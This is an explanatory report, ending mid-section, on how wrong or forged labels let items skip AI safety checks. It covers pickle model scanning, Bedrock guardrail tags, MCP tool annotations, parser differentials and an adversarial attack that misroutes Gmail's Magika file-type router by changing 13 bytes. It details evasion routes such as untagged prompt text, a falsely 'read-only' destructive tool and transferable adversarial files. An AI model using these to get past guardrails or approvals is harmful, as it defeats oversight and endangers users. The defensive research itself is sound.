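# Misreported metadata and the routing of AI safety checks

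## How labels come to decide which safety checks run

A safety pipeline is a series of automated tests run on an item (a file, a message, or a request to run a program) before other software uses it. Many pipelines do not run every test on every item. They choose tests based on a label that came with the item, such as the ending of a file name or a field that marks an input as text. This saves time and money, but if the label is wrong, the test that would have caught the danger may never run.

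An item arrives with declared metadata, the description that its maker or sender attached to it. A router reads this metadata and decides which checks to run. A check is any test that can block or flag something, such as a malware scanner, a classifier that looks for harmful text, or a request for a person's approval. After the chosen checks run, the item goes to the consumer, the program or AI model that uses it. The consumer may rely on a different label from the one the router used.

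If the router chooses checks by a file's name but the consumer processes the file according to its bytes, the checks may not cover the danger those bytes pose. Some routers ignore the name and infer the file's type from its content. This gives the sender less influence over which checks run, but the router and the consumer can still interpret the same bytes differently.

Labels are of three kinds: the format of a file, the modality of an input (text, image, audio or video), and descriptive metadata such as tags on a prompt or flags on a tool. Different people write each kind, so the reasons for believing them differ too.

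### Model files and the hubs that host them

Developers save a trained AI model as one or more files, which contain the numbers that training produced (the weights) and sometimes instructions for rebuilding the rest of the model. Many developers publish these files on model hubs, websites where others can download them. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compared five hubs, one of which, Hugging Face, held more than 2.1 million models. The uploader chooses both the file format and the file name.

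The format matters because some formats carry instructions as well as numbers. Digregorio and colleagues distinguish data-based formats, which describe a model declaratively, from code-based formats, which store program objects directly. The most important code-based format is pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a pickle file is a sequence of instructions that the loading program carries out in order. Some instructions import a function from a Python library, and others call it. Pickle needs these instructions to rebuild complicated objects, but they also let whoever made the file run code on the computer of whoever loads it, even if the loader has no bugs.

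Pickle is still in use, although safer formats exist, such as safetensors, which Hugging Face developed for storing weights. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories (project folders that hold models) created in the year to June 2026, and found pickle-based models in 929 of them, or 9.3%. The publishers of these models included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular model had 7.2 million downloads a month.

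Hugging Face therefore scans what people upload. Every file goes through ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program that Hugging Face says does not cover pickle exploits. A separate scan lists the functions that a pickle file would import and highlights suspicious ones, reading the instructions without executing them. This scan runs only on pickled files, so something must first identify them. Hugging Face also uses scanners from two other companies, Protect AI and JFrog. Protect AI's scanner covers pickle, Keras and other exploits, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page. According to the corresponding page for JFrog's scanner, code inside model weights is not always malicious, so a scanner has to analyse the code rather than reject every file that contains some. If the scans find nothing, the hub marks the model "Safe". None of the other four hubs that Digregorio and colleagues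 examined documented any such scanning.

A router that sends only code-based files to the code scanners may let unsafe files through. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws in Keras and Skops, two libraries that rely on data-based formats for security, and each flaw let a model file run code on loading. Even a correct format label describes only how someone stored the model, not what the loader will do with it.

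### Guardrails and the kind of content

A guardrail is a classifier that runs before or after an AI model and blocks harmful inputs or outputs. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock offers one that checks both the user's prompt and the model's reply against a set of filters. OpenAI offers developers a moderation model that scores content for 13 categories of harm. For these tools, the label is usually a field in the request that marks each piece of content as text or an image. The application's code fills in this field, sometimes using information from a user or another program.

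That field matters a lot because a check built for text may not work on a picture. Of the 13 categories in OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, seven work on text only, including harassment, hate and advice on illicit acts. The other six, which cover violence, self-harm and some sexual content, also work on images. The model doesn't accept audio or video, according to OpenAI's *omni-moderation* page, so an application that accepts voice messages needs another check for them.

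### Tags on a prompt and flags on a tool

Descriptive metadata is a more loosely defined category. It records where a piece of text came from or how a program behaves, and a router can use it to set how much scrutiny the text or program gets.

Bedrock's tags are a simple case. A prompt to a deployed model often combines the developer's standing instructions, documents from a search, earlier conversation and the user's latest question. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* describes how the developer can tag the parts that the guardrail should check. The guardrail then skips everything outside the tags. If there are no tags, it checks the whole prompt, but the filter for prompt attacks (attempts to override the developer's instructions) does not work. A developer who tags only part of a prompt is in effect treating the rest as safe, even though it may include search results the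 developer has never seen. AWS also recommends putting a new random string in the tags for each request so that users cannot predict the tags and forge a boundary.

Tool flags are used with AI agents, which are AI models that act through other software. An agent searches, edits files, queries databases, and uses the results to choose its next action. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic launched. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes how developers expose data and tools through MCP servers, and how AI applications connect to those servers as clients. The tools can be as ordinary as a search engine or a calculator, which are Model Context Protocol's own examples. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported that by July 2026 developers were downloading the standard's main software kits nearly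 half a billion times a month. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported that downloads had grown fourfold within the year.

Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each tool has a name, a description and a specification of the inputs it expects. The model reads these, picks a tool and supplies the inputs. The client sends the call to the server, which runs the tool and returns a result, declaring whether each part is text, an image or audio. The server's author may also add tool annotations, which are flags that describe the tool's behaviour, for instance that it only reads data and changes nothing. A client can use that flag to skip the dialog in which a user approves the action, so the tool's author can influence whether the user is asked.

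Other checks may not cover this metadata either. When OpenAI's moderation is applied to a request that involves tools, it scores the inputs to a tool call and the tool's output where they appear in the conversation, but not tool names, descriptions or input specifications.

### Why pipelines route at all

Systems use labels to choose checks partly because some checks make sense for only one file type. For example, a photograph has no imports for a pickle file scan to list. The other reason is the cost of running every check on every file.

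Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond F1*, timed three open-source model scanners on the same 170 synthetic files. The median scan took 65 milliseconds with Fickling, 963 milliseconds with ModelAudit and 14.3 seconds with ModelScan. These figures include the time to start each program, and Lan and colleagues warn against applying them to other machines. At these speeds, scanning one file from each of Hugging Face's 2.1 million models, one after another, would take about a day and a half with Fickling and most of a year with ModelScan. Gmail sorts attachments by type before choosing scanners for them.

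Guardrails face the same pressure on every message. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, which screen for help with weapons of mass destruction among other things, added about 23% to the cost of running the model, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Their replacement works in two stages. In one version, a light classifier screened every exchange and passed roughly 10% of traffic to a more accurate and more expensive one. This cut the cost by a factor of 5.4 compared with a single classifier that read everything. Only part of that saving came from routing, since updating the expensive classifier gave a threefold saving by itself. A later version, whose first stage reads the model's internal activations, adds about 1% to the cost of running the model by Anthropic's estimate. The drawback of such designs, according to *Exstill* (2026),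 a paper about a processor for language models, is that the strong classifier sees only what the light one flags.

The first stage routes by inference from the exchange itself, so a sender has to mislead a classifier rather than just fill in a field. Reading a label is attractive because it takes even less computation. The July 2026 revision of MCP requires requests sent over the web to name the operation in a header, so that gateways can route traffic without inspecting the body, according to the release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The revision also requires servers to reject any request whose header and body don't match. A router that relies on labels can be reasonably safe if something downstream compares them with the contents.

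### How a label comes to be wrong

The obvious cause of a false label is deceit. According to a post on the Model Context Protocol project's blog, a server can mark a tool as read-only and have it delete the user's files. This is why the specification requires clients to distrust annotations unless they come from a trusted server. Trusting the source is a limited remedy, however. Hugging Face notes that a signed upload establishes where a file came from but does not guarantee that it is safe.

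Carelessness probably shapes everyday traffic more than deliberate misreporting does. According to the same post, many MCP servers ship with no annotations. The standard prescribes cautious assumptions for such tools, but clients vary in how strictly they apply them. The router still has to handle an item when its label is missing rather than false.

Sometimes a careful author could honestly defend more than one label. One MCP flag records whether a tool deals with the outside world, but "outside" may mean beyond the user's machine or beyond the company's network, depending on where the server runs. File extensions can also be ambiguous. Qin and colleagues collected files whose extensions suggested that they might contain pickle data, and 1,266 of them had no valid scan result on Hugging Face. On closer inspection, 685 of these used pickle, 580 did not, and one was inaccessible. The extensions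 are compatible with both pickle and other formats, so nobody need have lied about any of these files.

A router usually cannot distinguish between these causes. The difference matters to its designer because better documentation may prevent careless errors but will not stop deliberate misreporting, and honest reporting does not resolve a label that has two reasonable readings.

### What a check can return

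A check that receives an item has four possible results: cleared, flagged, unfinished and unsupported. Unfinished means the check crashed or ran out of time, and unsupported means it cannot analyse that type of item. In both of these no-verdict outcomes, the check ends without a security judgement. A default-permit pipeline then lets the item through, while a default-deny pipeline holds it until some check clears it.

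Security services have long lists of codes for these results. Google Threat Intelligence's *File Analyses* documents the results that antivirus engines return on a file. Besides "harmless", "suspicious" and "malicious", it has separate codes for timeouts, failures and unsupported types. It also has "undetected", which could be mistaken for a clean result but is defined as the engine having no opinion. Lan and colleagues make similar distinctions for model scanners, and add a category for warnings about something other than security, such as licensing.

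Users and programs can easily miss these distinctions. On Hugging Face, a file with neither a clean nor an infected badge may be waiting for a malware scan or being scanned, or its scan may have failed, according to the site's *Malware Scanning* page. OpenAI's moderation guide states that an image sent without text receives a score of 0 in the text-only categories. A program that reads only the score will treat a category that doesn't apply to images as one in which nothing was found. Another field lists the input types each score applies to and is empty for those categories, but the developer has to know to check it. If the moderation step fails altogether, the developer may get an error instead of scores and has to test for that too.

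### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can establish that a checker and a consumer may disagree, and under what conditions no checker could rule this out, but not how often they disagree. Controlled experiments provide the best evidence about cause because they can keep the content fixed and change only the label, or count how many items leave a check without a verdict. Their results apply only to the files and versions that the experimenters chose. Lan and colleagues, for example, built all of their files artificially.

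Vulnerability reports prove that a particular version of a product failed, and often record the repair. They are poor evidence of how often such failures occur, because researchers look where they expect to find flaws and rarely publish results for products that held up. Specifications and product documents describe what a system should do when a label is missing or a check fails, but practice can differ, as the MCP project acknowledges about its own cautious defaults. Measurements of deployed systems are the best evidence of how common bad labels and missing verdicts are. However, a missing scan result shows only that a file wasn't checked, and researchers can only occasionally tell whether an attack got through as a result.

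## Theory: why a checker and a consumer disagree, and why the default matters

A wrong label does harm by causing the router to skip a check that the item needs. In a simple model, every item has a declared type, d, which comes from its label, and a real type, t, which is how the consumer will read it. The router looks up d and runs the corresponding set of checks, C(d). But the danger depends on how the consumer reads the item, so the set of checks needed for safety, R(t), depends on t. The missing checks are those in R(t) but not in C(d).

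Suppose that pickle files need an antivirus scan and an import scan, while plain weights files need only the antivirus scan. If a pickle file is labeled as plain weights, the router skips the import scan. If a plain weights file is labeled as a pickle, the router runs an unnecessary import scan, which wastes some time. A false label is therefore harmful only when it removes a check that the real type needs. A router that runs every check on every item avoids missing checks, but it no longer selects checks by type.

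A correct label doesn't guarantee safety either. If d and t are the same but the router's table lists too few checks for that type, R(t) still contains checks that C(d) lacks. The flaws that Digregorio and colleagues found in Keras and Skops are of this kind, because R(t) contained more checks than a router would run if it treated data-based formats as safe.

The real type also depends on the program that opens the file. If two programs treat the same file differently, it has two real types, t₁ and t₂, and safety requires running all the checks in both R(t₁) and R(t₂). A model hub doesn't know which programs will load the files it hosts, so it can only estimate t.

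### What misrouting does to the miss rate

Let m be the share of harmful items that the router sends to the wrong check. Let s be the share of harmful items that the right check catches, and s′ the share that the wrong check catches. The share of harmful items that get through is then

miss rate = (1 − m)(1 − s) + m(1 − s′).

The first term is the share of harmful items that reach the right check but are missed, and the second is the share that go to the wrong check and are missed there. Suppose the right check catches 99% of the harmful items it receives (s = 0.99) and the wrong check catches none (s′ = 0). Without misrouting, 1% of harmful items get through. If the router misroutes 1% of harmful items, the miss rate nearly doubles, to 1.99%. If it misroutes 90% of harmful items, the miss rate is 90.1%.

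Rewriting the formula as (1 − s) + m(s − s′) separates the check's own misses from those that misrouting adds. The table shows what happens when either check improves.

| Share misrouted (m) | s = 0.99, s′ = 0 | s = 0.999, s′ = 0 | s = 0.99, s′ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 1.99% | 1.10% | 1.49% |
| 0.1 | 10.9% | 10.1% | 5.9% |
| 0.9 | 90.1% | 90.0% | 45.1% |

Making the specialised check ten times better helps a lot when routing is perfect but does almost nothing when m is large, because most harmful items never reach it. It then helps more to improve the checking that misrouted items receive. A mediocre check that runs on everything and catches half of what the specialised check would have caught roughly halves the damage.

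A router's overall accuracy may reveal little about m, because it is usually an average over all items and harmful items are rare. Suppose one item in a thousand is harmful, and the router handles every harmless item correctly but misroutes 90% of the harmful ones. Its overall accuracy is 99.91%, but the miss rate is 90.1%. More generally, if the router's overall error rate is e and the harmful share of traffic is h, m can be as high as e/h, capped at 1. An average accuracy of 99% therefore puts no limit on m unless more than 1% of the traffic is harmful.

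This matters more when senders choose their inputs, because errors then need not fall equally on harmful and harmless items. If the router relies on declared metadata, a hostile sender can supply a false label, and m for that sender's items may be close to 1. Inferring the type from content makes this harder, but most routers are deterministic, so an error that a sender finds once may keep working until somebody fixes it. Average accuracy is a reasonable guide to how a router handles honest mistakes, but for hostile senders the relevant figure is its error rate on items chosen to cause errors.

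For simplicity, the formula assumes that each item has one right check and that s is the same for every harmful item that reaches that check. A check's published detection rate also comes from a particular test set, so attackers can lower s as well as raise m.

### How two programs read the same bytes differently

A router that infers the type from content can still disagree with the consumer, because their parsers can differ. A parser turns a string of bytes into a structure the rest of the program can use, usually a tree. For an archive, the tree might record that it contains three files, each with a name and a length. When two parsers produce different structures from the same bytes, the discrepancy is called a parser differential.

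Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, is a branch of security research that uses the theory of formal languages to study this. A file format is a language, meaning the set of all byte strings that count as valid files, and a grammar is the rules that define which strings belong. Every program that takes input contains some code that accepts valid strings and rejects others. According to a page of slogans from LANGSEC, programmers often write this code ad hoc and scatter it among the code that acts on the input. Such a program can act on the beginning of a file before it detects that the end is malformed. The field's best-known slogan is "Full Recognition Before Processing!", meaning that a program should check that the whole input is valid before it acts on any of it.

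Full recognition protects one program, but a pipeline contains at least two. In *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) argue that components that exchange data are secure only if their parsers perform equivalent computations on it. Their main example is the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. They found many cases in which the browser relying on a certificate read it differently from the authority that signed it, and so took the authority to have vouched for something it had not.

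The argument extends to any checker that is separate from the program it protects. Sassaman and colleagues apply it to intrusion detection systems, which monitor the traffic going to a vulnerable program. Such a system can catch an attack only if it interprets the traffic as the target will, at least in the places that attackers use. Its designers therefore replace the problem of deciding which inputs are safe with that of showing that two programs compute the same thing. Sassaman and colleagues call this "hardly an improvement in the long run", though they accept that a monitor may make some progress against well-known attacks. They prefer to fix the target's own input handling. A model hub can't do that because other people write the programs that load its files. For a hub, the argument is therefore a reason not to rely on the scanner alone.

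In the early model of a parser differential, two parsers, P₁ and P₂, accept the same valid input w and build different trees from it. Ali and Smith, in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, compared this model with 18 known examples and found that it left out a lot. Often w was invalid, and both parsers should have rejected it. They disagreed because each handled the error differently.

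In other examples, the parsers built the same tree but interpreted it differently. One, at the software company GitLab, resembles the problem of misreported labels. A proxy used the method at the start of each request to choose how to handle it, but the server behind the proxy also accepted a separate field that could override the method. Some requests could therefore skip the proxy's processing. Comparing parse trees would not have revealed the problem, because the proxy parsed the field correctly but ignored it.

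Missing rules in a standard can have the same effect. JSON, a common text format for exchanging data, stores values under names. Its specification recommends but doesn't require unique names within an object, and doesn't define which value counts if a name appears twice. Ali and Smith note that JSON parsers often differ in which one they use. Programs can also diverge after parsing, when each converts the input into its own standard form.

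Ali and Smith count people as parsers too. In a malware campaign that HP reported in 2022, attackers named an embedded file so that its name seemed to be part of the PDF reader's own message, and a hurried user could mistake the prompt for reassurance. A request for human approval can fail in this way because the person and the program understand the same words differently.

Parser differentials can affect both the routing of an item and the check itself. In *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit*, Jana and Shmatikov (2012) distinguished two weaknesses in antivirus scanners, mistaking a file's type and misreading its structure, and found both in all 36 scanners they tested. A mistake about type raises m in the formula because the item goes to the wrong check, which better routing can help prevent. Better routing can't help with a mistake about structure, which lowers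 s. The item already goes to the right check, but the check examines something other than what the consumer will use.

### How far the undecidability result reaches

No general method can prove that a checker and a consumer always agree on complex formats. Whether two grammars define the same language is decidable for regular languages, which a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise, and for deterministic context-free languages, which allow nesting but can be parsed without guessing between alternatives. The question is undecidable for context-free grammars in general and for anything more expressive, meaning that no procedure can answer it correctly in every case and be sure to finish.

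Many everyday formats lie beyond that boundary. According to Sassaman and colleagues, a format is not context-free if one value determines the structure of another part. A length field does this by fixing where the next piece of data ends. Most network protocols and many file formats have length fields.

The result rules out only a single procedure that works for all pairs of grammars. A proof about a particular pair may still be possible. The easiest way to make two parsers agree is to use the same parser in both places. Dejector, a 2005 tool that screens database queries, took its grammar directly from PostgreSQL, the database it protected. The drawback, Sassaman and colleagues point out, is that this tied Dejector to one revision of PostgreSQL's parser.

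The theorem does not strictly apply to most real formats. Lucas, Anantharaman and Smith observe in *Seventy Years of Parsing* that most practical formats contain only finitely many valid files, because a length field has a fixed number of bits and so limits how much data can follow. A computer could in principle run two parsers on every possible file and compare the results, but there are more possible files than atoms in the universe, so developers cannot do this in practice.

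Two grammars are structurally equivalent if they accept the same strings and build matching trees for each one. This condition is stricter than plain equivalence, yet it is decidable for all context-free grammars, whereas plain equivalence is not. Ali and Smith describe a possible test that puts a pair of brackets around whatever each grammar rule produces, so that the brackets record the tree. The bracketed grammars are deterministic, and equivalence is decidable for deterministic grammars. Structural equivalence is also closer to what a safety check needs, because a scanner has to agree with the consumer about what is inside a file as well as whether the file is valid. However, context-free grammars can't express length fields, so the method doesn't cover formats such as ZIP and PNG.

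Decidable equivalence doesn't guarantee that parsers agree, either. Lucas and colleagues place JSON in a class for which equivalence is decidable, but JSON parsers still disagree about repeated names. A proof that two JSON grammars match would not reveal this disagreement, which is about what the text means.

Usually there is no grammar to compare. According to Ali and Smith, real programs often spread their parsing through the code, and one program they examined parsed its input with a text-search command. Researchers therefore look for differentials by giving both programs generated inputs and comparing the results. This testing has uncovered many, but it can rarely rule out a disagreement between a checker and a consumer, which is probably the most useful part of the theory for someone designing a pipeline.

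Formats that carry code raise a further difficulty. Even if a scanner and a loader parse a pickle file's structure identically, the file may call functions whose effects no scanner can predict in every case. Lucas and colleagues similarly point out that checking whether JavaScript in a PDF file is well formed is feasible, but whether it will run without error is undecidable. A scanner can avoid the problem by refusing every call it doesn't recognise as harmless, but it will then refuse some harmless files.

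### Fail-safe defaults and complete mediation

Because a checker may disagree with the consumer, a pipeline needs a rule for doubtful cases. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the classic advice in eight design principles for shared computers. Two of these principles apply directly to routing.

Fail-safe defaults is the principle that a system should "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". The system denies access by default and identifies the conditions under which it grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder, who credit the idea to E. Glaser in 1965, defend it by comparing how the two designs fail. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to block someone who should have access, and that person soon complains, whereas a mistake in a mechanism that excludes people tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed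 in normal use.

Complete mediation is the principle that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". It covers start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation. Saltzer and Schroeder also want designers to be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the facts may have changed. A "Safe" badge on a model is a remembered result, and it can go out of date when somebody replaces the file or improves the scanner.

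Default-permit routing violates the principle of fail-safe defaults because it treats the absence of an objection as permission. It can still satisfy complete mediation, since every item may pass through the router and receive some check. Complete mediation fails when part of the input reaches no check, as happens with text outside the tags in Amazon's Bedrock guardrail. A designer can fix one of these faults without fixing the other.

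Saltzer and Schroeder were concerned with who may use a file, while a malware scanner checks whether the file is dangerous, so their principles apply here only by analogy. But their argument about mistakes applies well. If a default-deny pipeline misroutes a harmless model, its publisher will ask why it is stuck, whereas if a default-permit pipeline misroutes a malicious one, the first sign may be a compromised computer.

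Default-deny can act on a missing verdict only if the check reports that the verdict is missing. Suppose again that m = 0.9, s = 0.99 and the wrong check catches nothing. Let a be the share of misrouted harmful items for which the wrong check reports that it has no verdict, for example because it doesn't support the type. A default-deny pipeline holds those items, so the miss rate becomes (1 − m)(1 − s) + m(1 − a). With a = 0.8, it falls from 90.1% to 18.1%. If the wrong check clears everything it receives, a = 0 and default-deny makes no difference. OpenAI's moderation model comes close to this when it returns a score of 0 for an image in a category that works only on text.

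Holding items also has a drawback, since many of them will be harmless. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, psychological acceptability, requires protection to be easy enough that people apply it routinely and correctly. Users may switch off a pipeline that holds every unfamiliar file. A safe default also doesn't have to block everything. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which lets people out in an emergency but doesn't let anyone in. Saltzer and Schroeder write that their principles are not absolute rules and "serve best as warnings". Choosing default-permit for a low-risk item isn't necessarily wrong, but the designer needs a reason for it.

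### The case for tolerant software

Much of the Internet was built on advice that seems to recommend the opposite. In standards from January 1980, Jon Postel wrote that software should be conservative in what it sends and liberal in what it receives, which became known as Postel's principle, or the robustness principle. According to *The Robustness Principle Reconsidered*, the principle was meant to make independently written network software work together as widely as possible.

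There is a good case for tolerating faulty input. Thomson and Schinazi (2023), in *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, an Internet Architecture Board document, accept that specifications will always be imperfect and that a protocol in use is worth far more than a perfect specification. Tolerance helped the early Internet grow while its standards were still unsettled. It also helps when ordinary people write the input, as with web pages, and when nobody can update the software at the other end. People may not follow a rule that is too strict. The standard for BGP, the protocol networks use to exchange routes, once required a router to reset its connection after an invalid update. Many operators used milder responses, such as treating the affected route as withdrawn, and a revised standard in 2015 adopted precise rules based on that practice.

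Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2012), in *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle*, reply that programmers have read the principle too generously. One early version told software to accept technical errors "where the meaning is still clear", which on a strict reading excludes ambiguous messages. A later version advised programmers to assume the network was full of malevolent senders. They propose a new rule, "Be definite about what you accept", and would allow tolerance mainly in simple formats. For example, a program can safely accept an unknown error code of fixed length because, unlike a damaged length field, it doesn't change how the program reads the rest of the message.

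Sassaman and colleagues also warn against accepting data because of where it came from, and Hugging Face gives a similar warning about signed uploads. If a trusted publisher mislabels a file by mistake, the file misses the same check it would have missed if the publisher had lied.

Thomson and Schinazi are more concerned with the long-term effects of tolerance. If existing programs accept a common error, new programs have to accept it too, and the error eventually becomes part of the standard in practice. If most programs reject errors, developers find and fix their mistakes early. Thomson and Schinazi therefore recommend keeping specifications up to date and, where possible, treating unspecified conditions as fatal errors. They add that this works only for software that people can update, and that shutting out old programs can split a protocol into incompatible versions. The board's approval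 was broad but not unanimous, because some people doubted that the advice applied everywhere.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because Thomson and Schinazi have no objection to a format that allows many variations if its specification defines exactly how to handle each one. The danger comes from programs that repair errors in their own ways. In a safety pipeline, a tolerant consumer can therefore be safe behind a strict checker, as long as the pipeline holds whatever the checker rejects. If the pipeline instead lets rejected items through as "unable to scan", a strict checker makes the pipeline less safe, because malformed files go unscanned to the tolerant consumer, which opens them. Researchers have found this combination in picklescan, an open-source scanner for pickle files.

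### Standard names, and what theory leaves open

Security specialists have names for these faults. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software weaknesses, lists "interpretation conflict" for two products that handle the same input differently. Its entry for relying on a file name or extension covers a router that relies on d without checking the content. "Failing open" means falling back to a less secure state after an error, as a default-permit pipeline does when a check crashes. "Type confusion" in the catalogue usually refers to a program handling an object in memory as the wrong type, but the same idea fits a router that treats a pickle file as plain weights. One incident can involve several of these faults, and fixing one may not fix the others.

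The formula turns m, s, s′ and a into a miss rate, but researchers have to measure those quantities on a real system. The undecidability result applies equally to parsers that disagree on one file in ten and parsers that disagree on one in a billion. Ali and Smith chose their examples to illustrate causes, so the examples don't show how often disagreements happen either. To estimate m under attack, researchers have to let someone choose the inputs to a working router and count its mistakes.

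## An experiment on Gmail's file-type router

In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on the router that sorts Gmail's attachments, then helped Google's engineers repair it. No other public study covers both the testing and the repair of a production router. All ten authors worked at Google or Google DeepMind, and seven had co-written the paper that introduced the router, so they could test the live service with permission and see their defence go into use.

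### Three stages of checking

According to Bursztein, in *How AI helps keeping Gmail inboxes malware free*, Gmail scans more than 300 billion attachments a week and has only milliseconds for each. Nasr and colleagues describe three stages. A fast scanner first compares the attachment with signatures, which are patterns found in known malware. If it finds no match, a router identifies the attachment's file type. The router then picks one or more specialised scanners, such as one for PDF files or Windows programs. These scanners are the most thorough and use the most computing power.

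Signatures alone would miss many malicious documents because these change so quickly. Bursztein reports that 63% of those that Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next. According to the same talk, a specialised AI scanner alone detected 36% of the malicious Office documents that Gmail caught in 2021, other scanners alone detected 12%, and both detected 52%. If the AI scanner had received none of them, the other scanners would still have caught about 64%. A document that misses its proper scanner may therefore still be caught, but it is much more likely to get through.

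### What Magika reads

Nasr and colleagues tested a router called Magika, a small neural network that Google released to the public in February 2024. Magika infers a file's type from its content and ignores its name. Gmail uses it alongside older methods of detecting file types.

Magika reads only 512 bytes each from the start, middle and end of a file (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024), so a huge file takes about as long as a small one, roughly 6 milliseconds on a single processor when files arrive in bulk. The network then gives a probability for each of 113 types. Each type has its own threshold, and if no type reaches its threshold, Magika returns a generic label, either "txt" or "unknown".

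Fratantonio and colleagues trained the network on 24 million files and tested it on another 1.2 million. Its average F1 score was 99%. The F1 score combines precision (the share of files given a label that really are that type) with recall (the share of files of that type that are given the label). The best older tool scored 88%, even when counting only the types it supported.

In everyday use, Gmail's new router sent 11% more files to the specialised AI document scanners than the previous system of handwritten rules did, according to *Magika* (2024), Google's blog post announcing the release. Fratantonio and colleagues estimate that Magika sends Office scanners several million files a day that they would not have received if Gmail had relied on older tools or file extensions. The share of files that the system could not identify fell to 3%, which is still billions of the hundreds of billions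 of files processed each week. Google does not say which scanners these files go to.

The F1 score is weaker evidence about malware than about ordinary files. Many of the test files came from VirusTotal, a service that runs submitted files through many antivirus engines. Fratantonio and colleagues excluded every VirusTotal file that any engine had flagged, because malware is more likely to disguise its type. This made the file-type labels used for scoring more reliable, but it removed many of the files for which routing matters most. They also warned that an attacker could alter a file so that Magika misidentified its type while the intended program still opened it, and that making Magika resistant would take significant work.

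### The weakness

Nasr and colleagues made Magika misidentify the file type in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes of a file. A misrouted file could miss the scanner meant for it.

In the miss-rate formula, m was therefore about 0.9 for altered files, despite the F1 score of 99% on ordinary ones.

Thirteen bytes is a tiny part of most files but nearly 1% of the 1,536 bytes that Magika reads. Google had also published the same network that Gmail was running, so anyone could study the production router on their own computer. The defences were meant to remove that advantage.

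### Five defences that fell short

Researchers have studied adversarial examples, inputs designed to mislead neural networks, for more than a decade without finding a complete defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore aimed only to make the router hard enough to fool that it would no longer be the weakest part of the pipeline. Gmail would run a private model that differed from the public one.

Keeping a model private does not fully protect it, because an input that fools one network often fools another that does the same job, an effect called transfer. Nasr and colleagues assumed a capable attacker who knows how Google designed and trained the private model, can collect similar files and can train imitations of it. The attacker does not have the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) or any secret settings. For each defence, they asked how often files altered to fool the imitations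 would also fool the private model.

The simplest defence was to train the same network again from a different random starting point. An attacker who had one imitation and changed 10 bytes succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 90% for an attacker who had the production model. But networks with the same design and similar training data tend to learn similar patterns. An attacker who trained several imitations did much better, and with enough of them came close to the success rate of an attacker who had the production model.

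Nasr and colleagues then changed the private model's architecture by altering the number and size of its layers. An attacker with only the published model had to change more bytes and succeeded less often. Training a varied set of imitations again restored much of the attacker's success. The attacker was still not guaranteed to succeed against a defender with a lot of computing power, but this defence depends on the defender being able to use more computing power than the attacker.

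Another option was to hide which parts of the file the private model reads. The model would still read 1,536 bytes in three slices, but the positions and proportions of the slices would be secret. This made attacks much harder to transfer at first, and it generally reduced accuracy on ordinary files only slightly. But there were too few sensible ways to choose the slices. An attacker who trained up to 4,096 imitations with different settings could succeed more than 90% of the time without knowing the right settings. The attacker could also use the deployed router's responses to test files to narrow down the settings, which reduced the computing needed.

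Another defense is adversarial training, in which the defender adds altered files, labeled with their true types, to the training data so that the network learns to classify them correctly. Nasr and colleagues tried this with changes of up to 5, 10 and 15 bytes. The network resisted changes of the size it had trained on, but larger ones succeeded almost every time. An attacker could also train imitations of the network in the same way.

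This protection lowered the router's accuracy on unaltered files from 99% to 97% with 10-byte training, which tripled the error rate, and to below 90% with 15-byte training. If the smaller drop carried over to 300 billion attachments a week, Gmail would misidentify about six billion more of them. Most would be harmless, but any malicious ones could miss the right scanner even if their senders had not tried to fool the router. Nasr and colleagues did not pursue this defence further.

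The fifth attempt used an idea from *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2022). Companies sometimes publish a small version of a large private model so that it can run on phones. In tests on 19 networks, Hong and colleagues found that publishing the small version could make the large one up to 100 times more vulnerable, and that the danger grew with the similarity between the two. Their remedy, similarity unpairing, retrains the published model to be less like the private one.

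The similarity that matters here is between the models' gradients. A gradient measures how much a model's error would change if each part of the input changed slightly. If two models have similar gradients, the same alteration is likely to mislead both. Nasr and colleagues retrained the public model to minimise

L = L_xe + λC_s,

where L_xe measures its errors in identifying file types, C_s measures how closely its gradients match those of the private model, and λ sets how much weight the second term gets. A public model with a low L is accurate but has different gradients from the private one.

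Unpairing barely affected the public model's accuracy, and it reduced how well attacks transferred to the private model when the attacker had only the public one. But an attacker who knew about the method could use it to train more models. With more of these models, the attacker could succeed 90% of the time while altering far fewer bytes.

### The defence that Gmail adopted

The final defence still relies on hidden preprocessing but gives it far more possible settings. It borrows from AES, a standard encryption method that scrambles data in 16-byte blocks using a secret key. AES normally applies at least ten rounds of scrambling, but Gmail's private model applies only one to each of its 96 input blocks. The network is trained to recognise file types from the scrambled bytes.

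The scrambling has to be weak enough for the network to learn from. In full encryption, changing one bit of a block unpredictably changes the whole block, which would hide most of the patterns that distinguish file types. When Nasr and colleagues added more rounds, accuracy dropped significantly. They also scrambled each block separately, so the same 16 bytes always give the same result. Cryptographers usually avoid this because it leaves patterns visible, but the classifier needs them. Linking each block to the previous one lowered accuracy more, probably because it hid these patterns.

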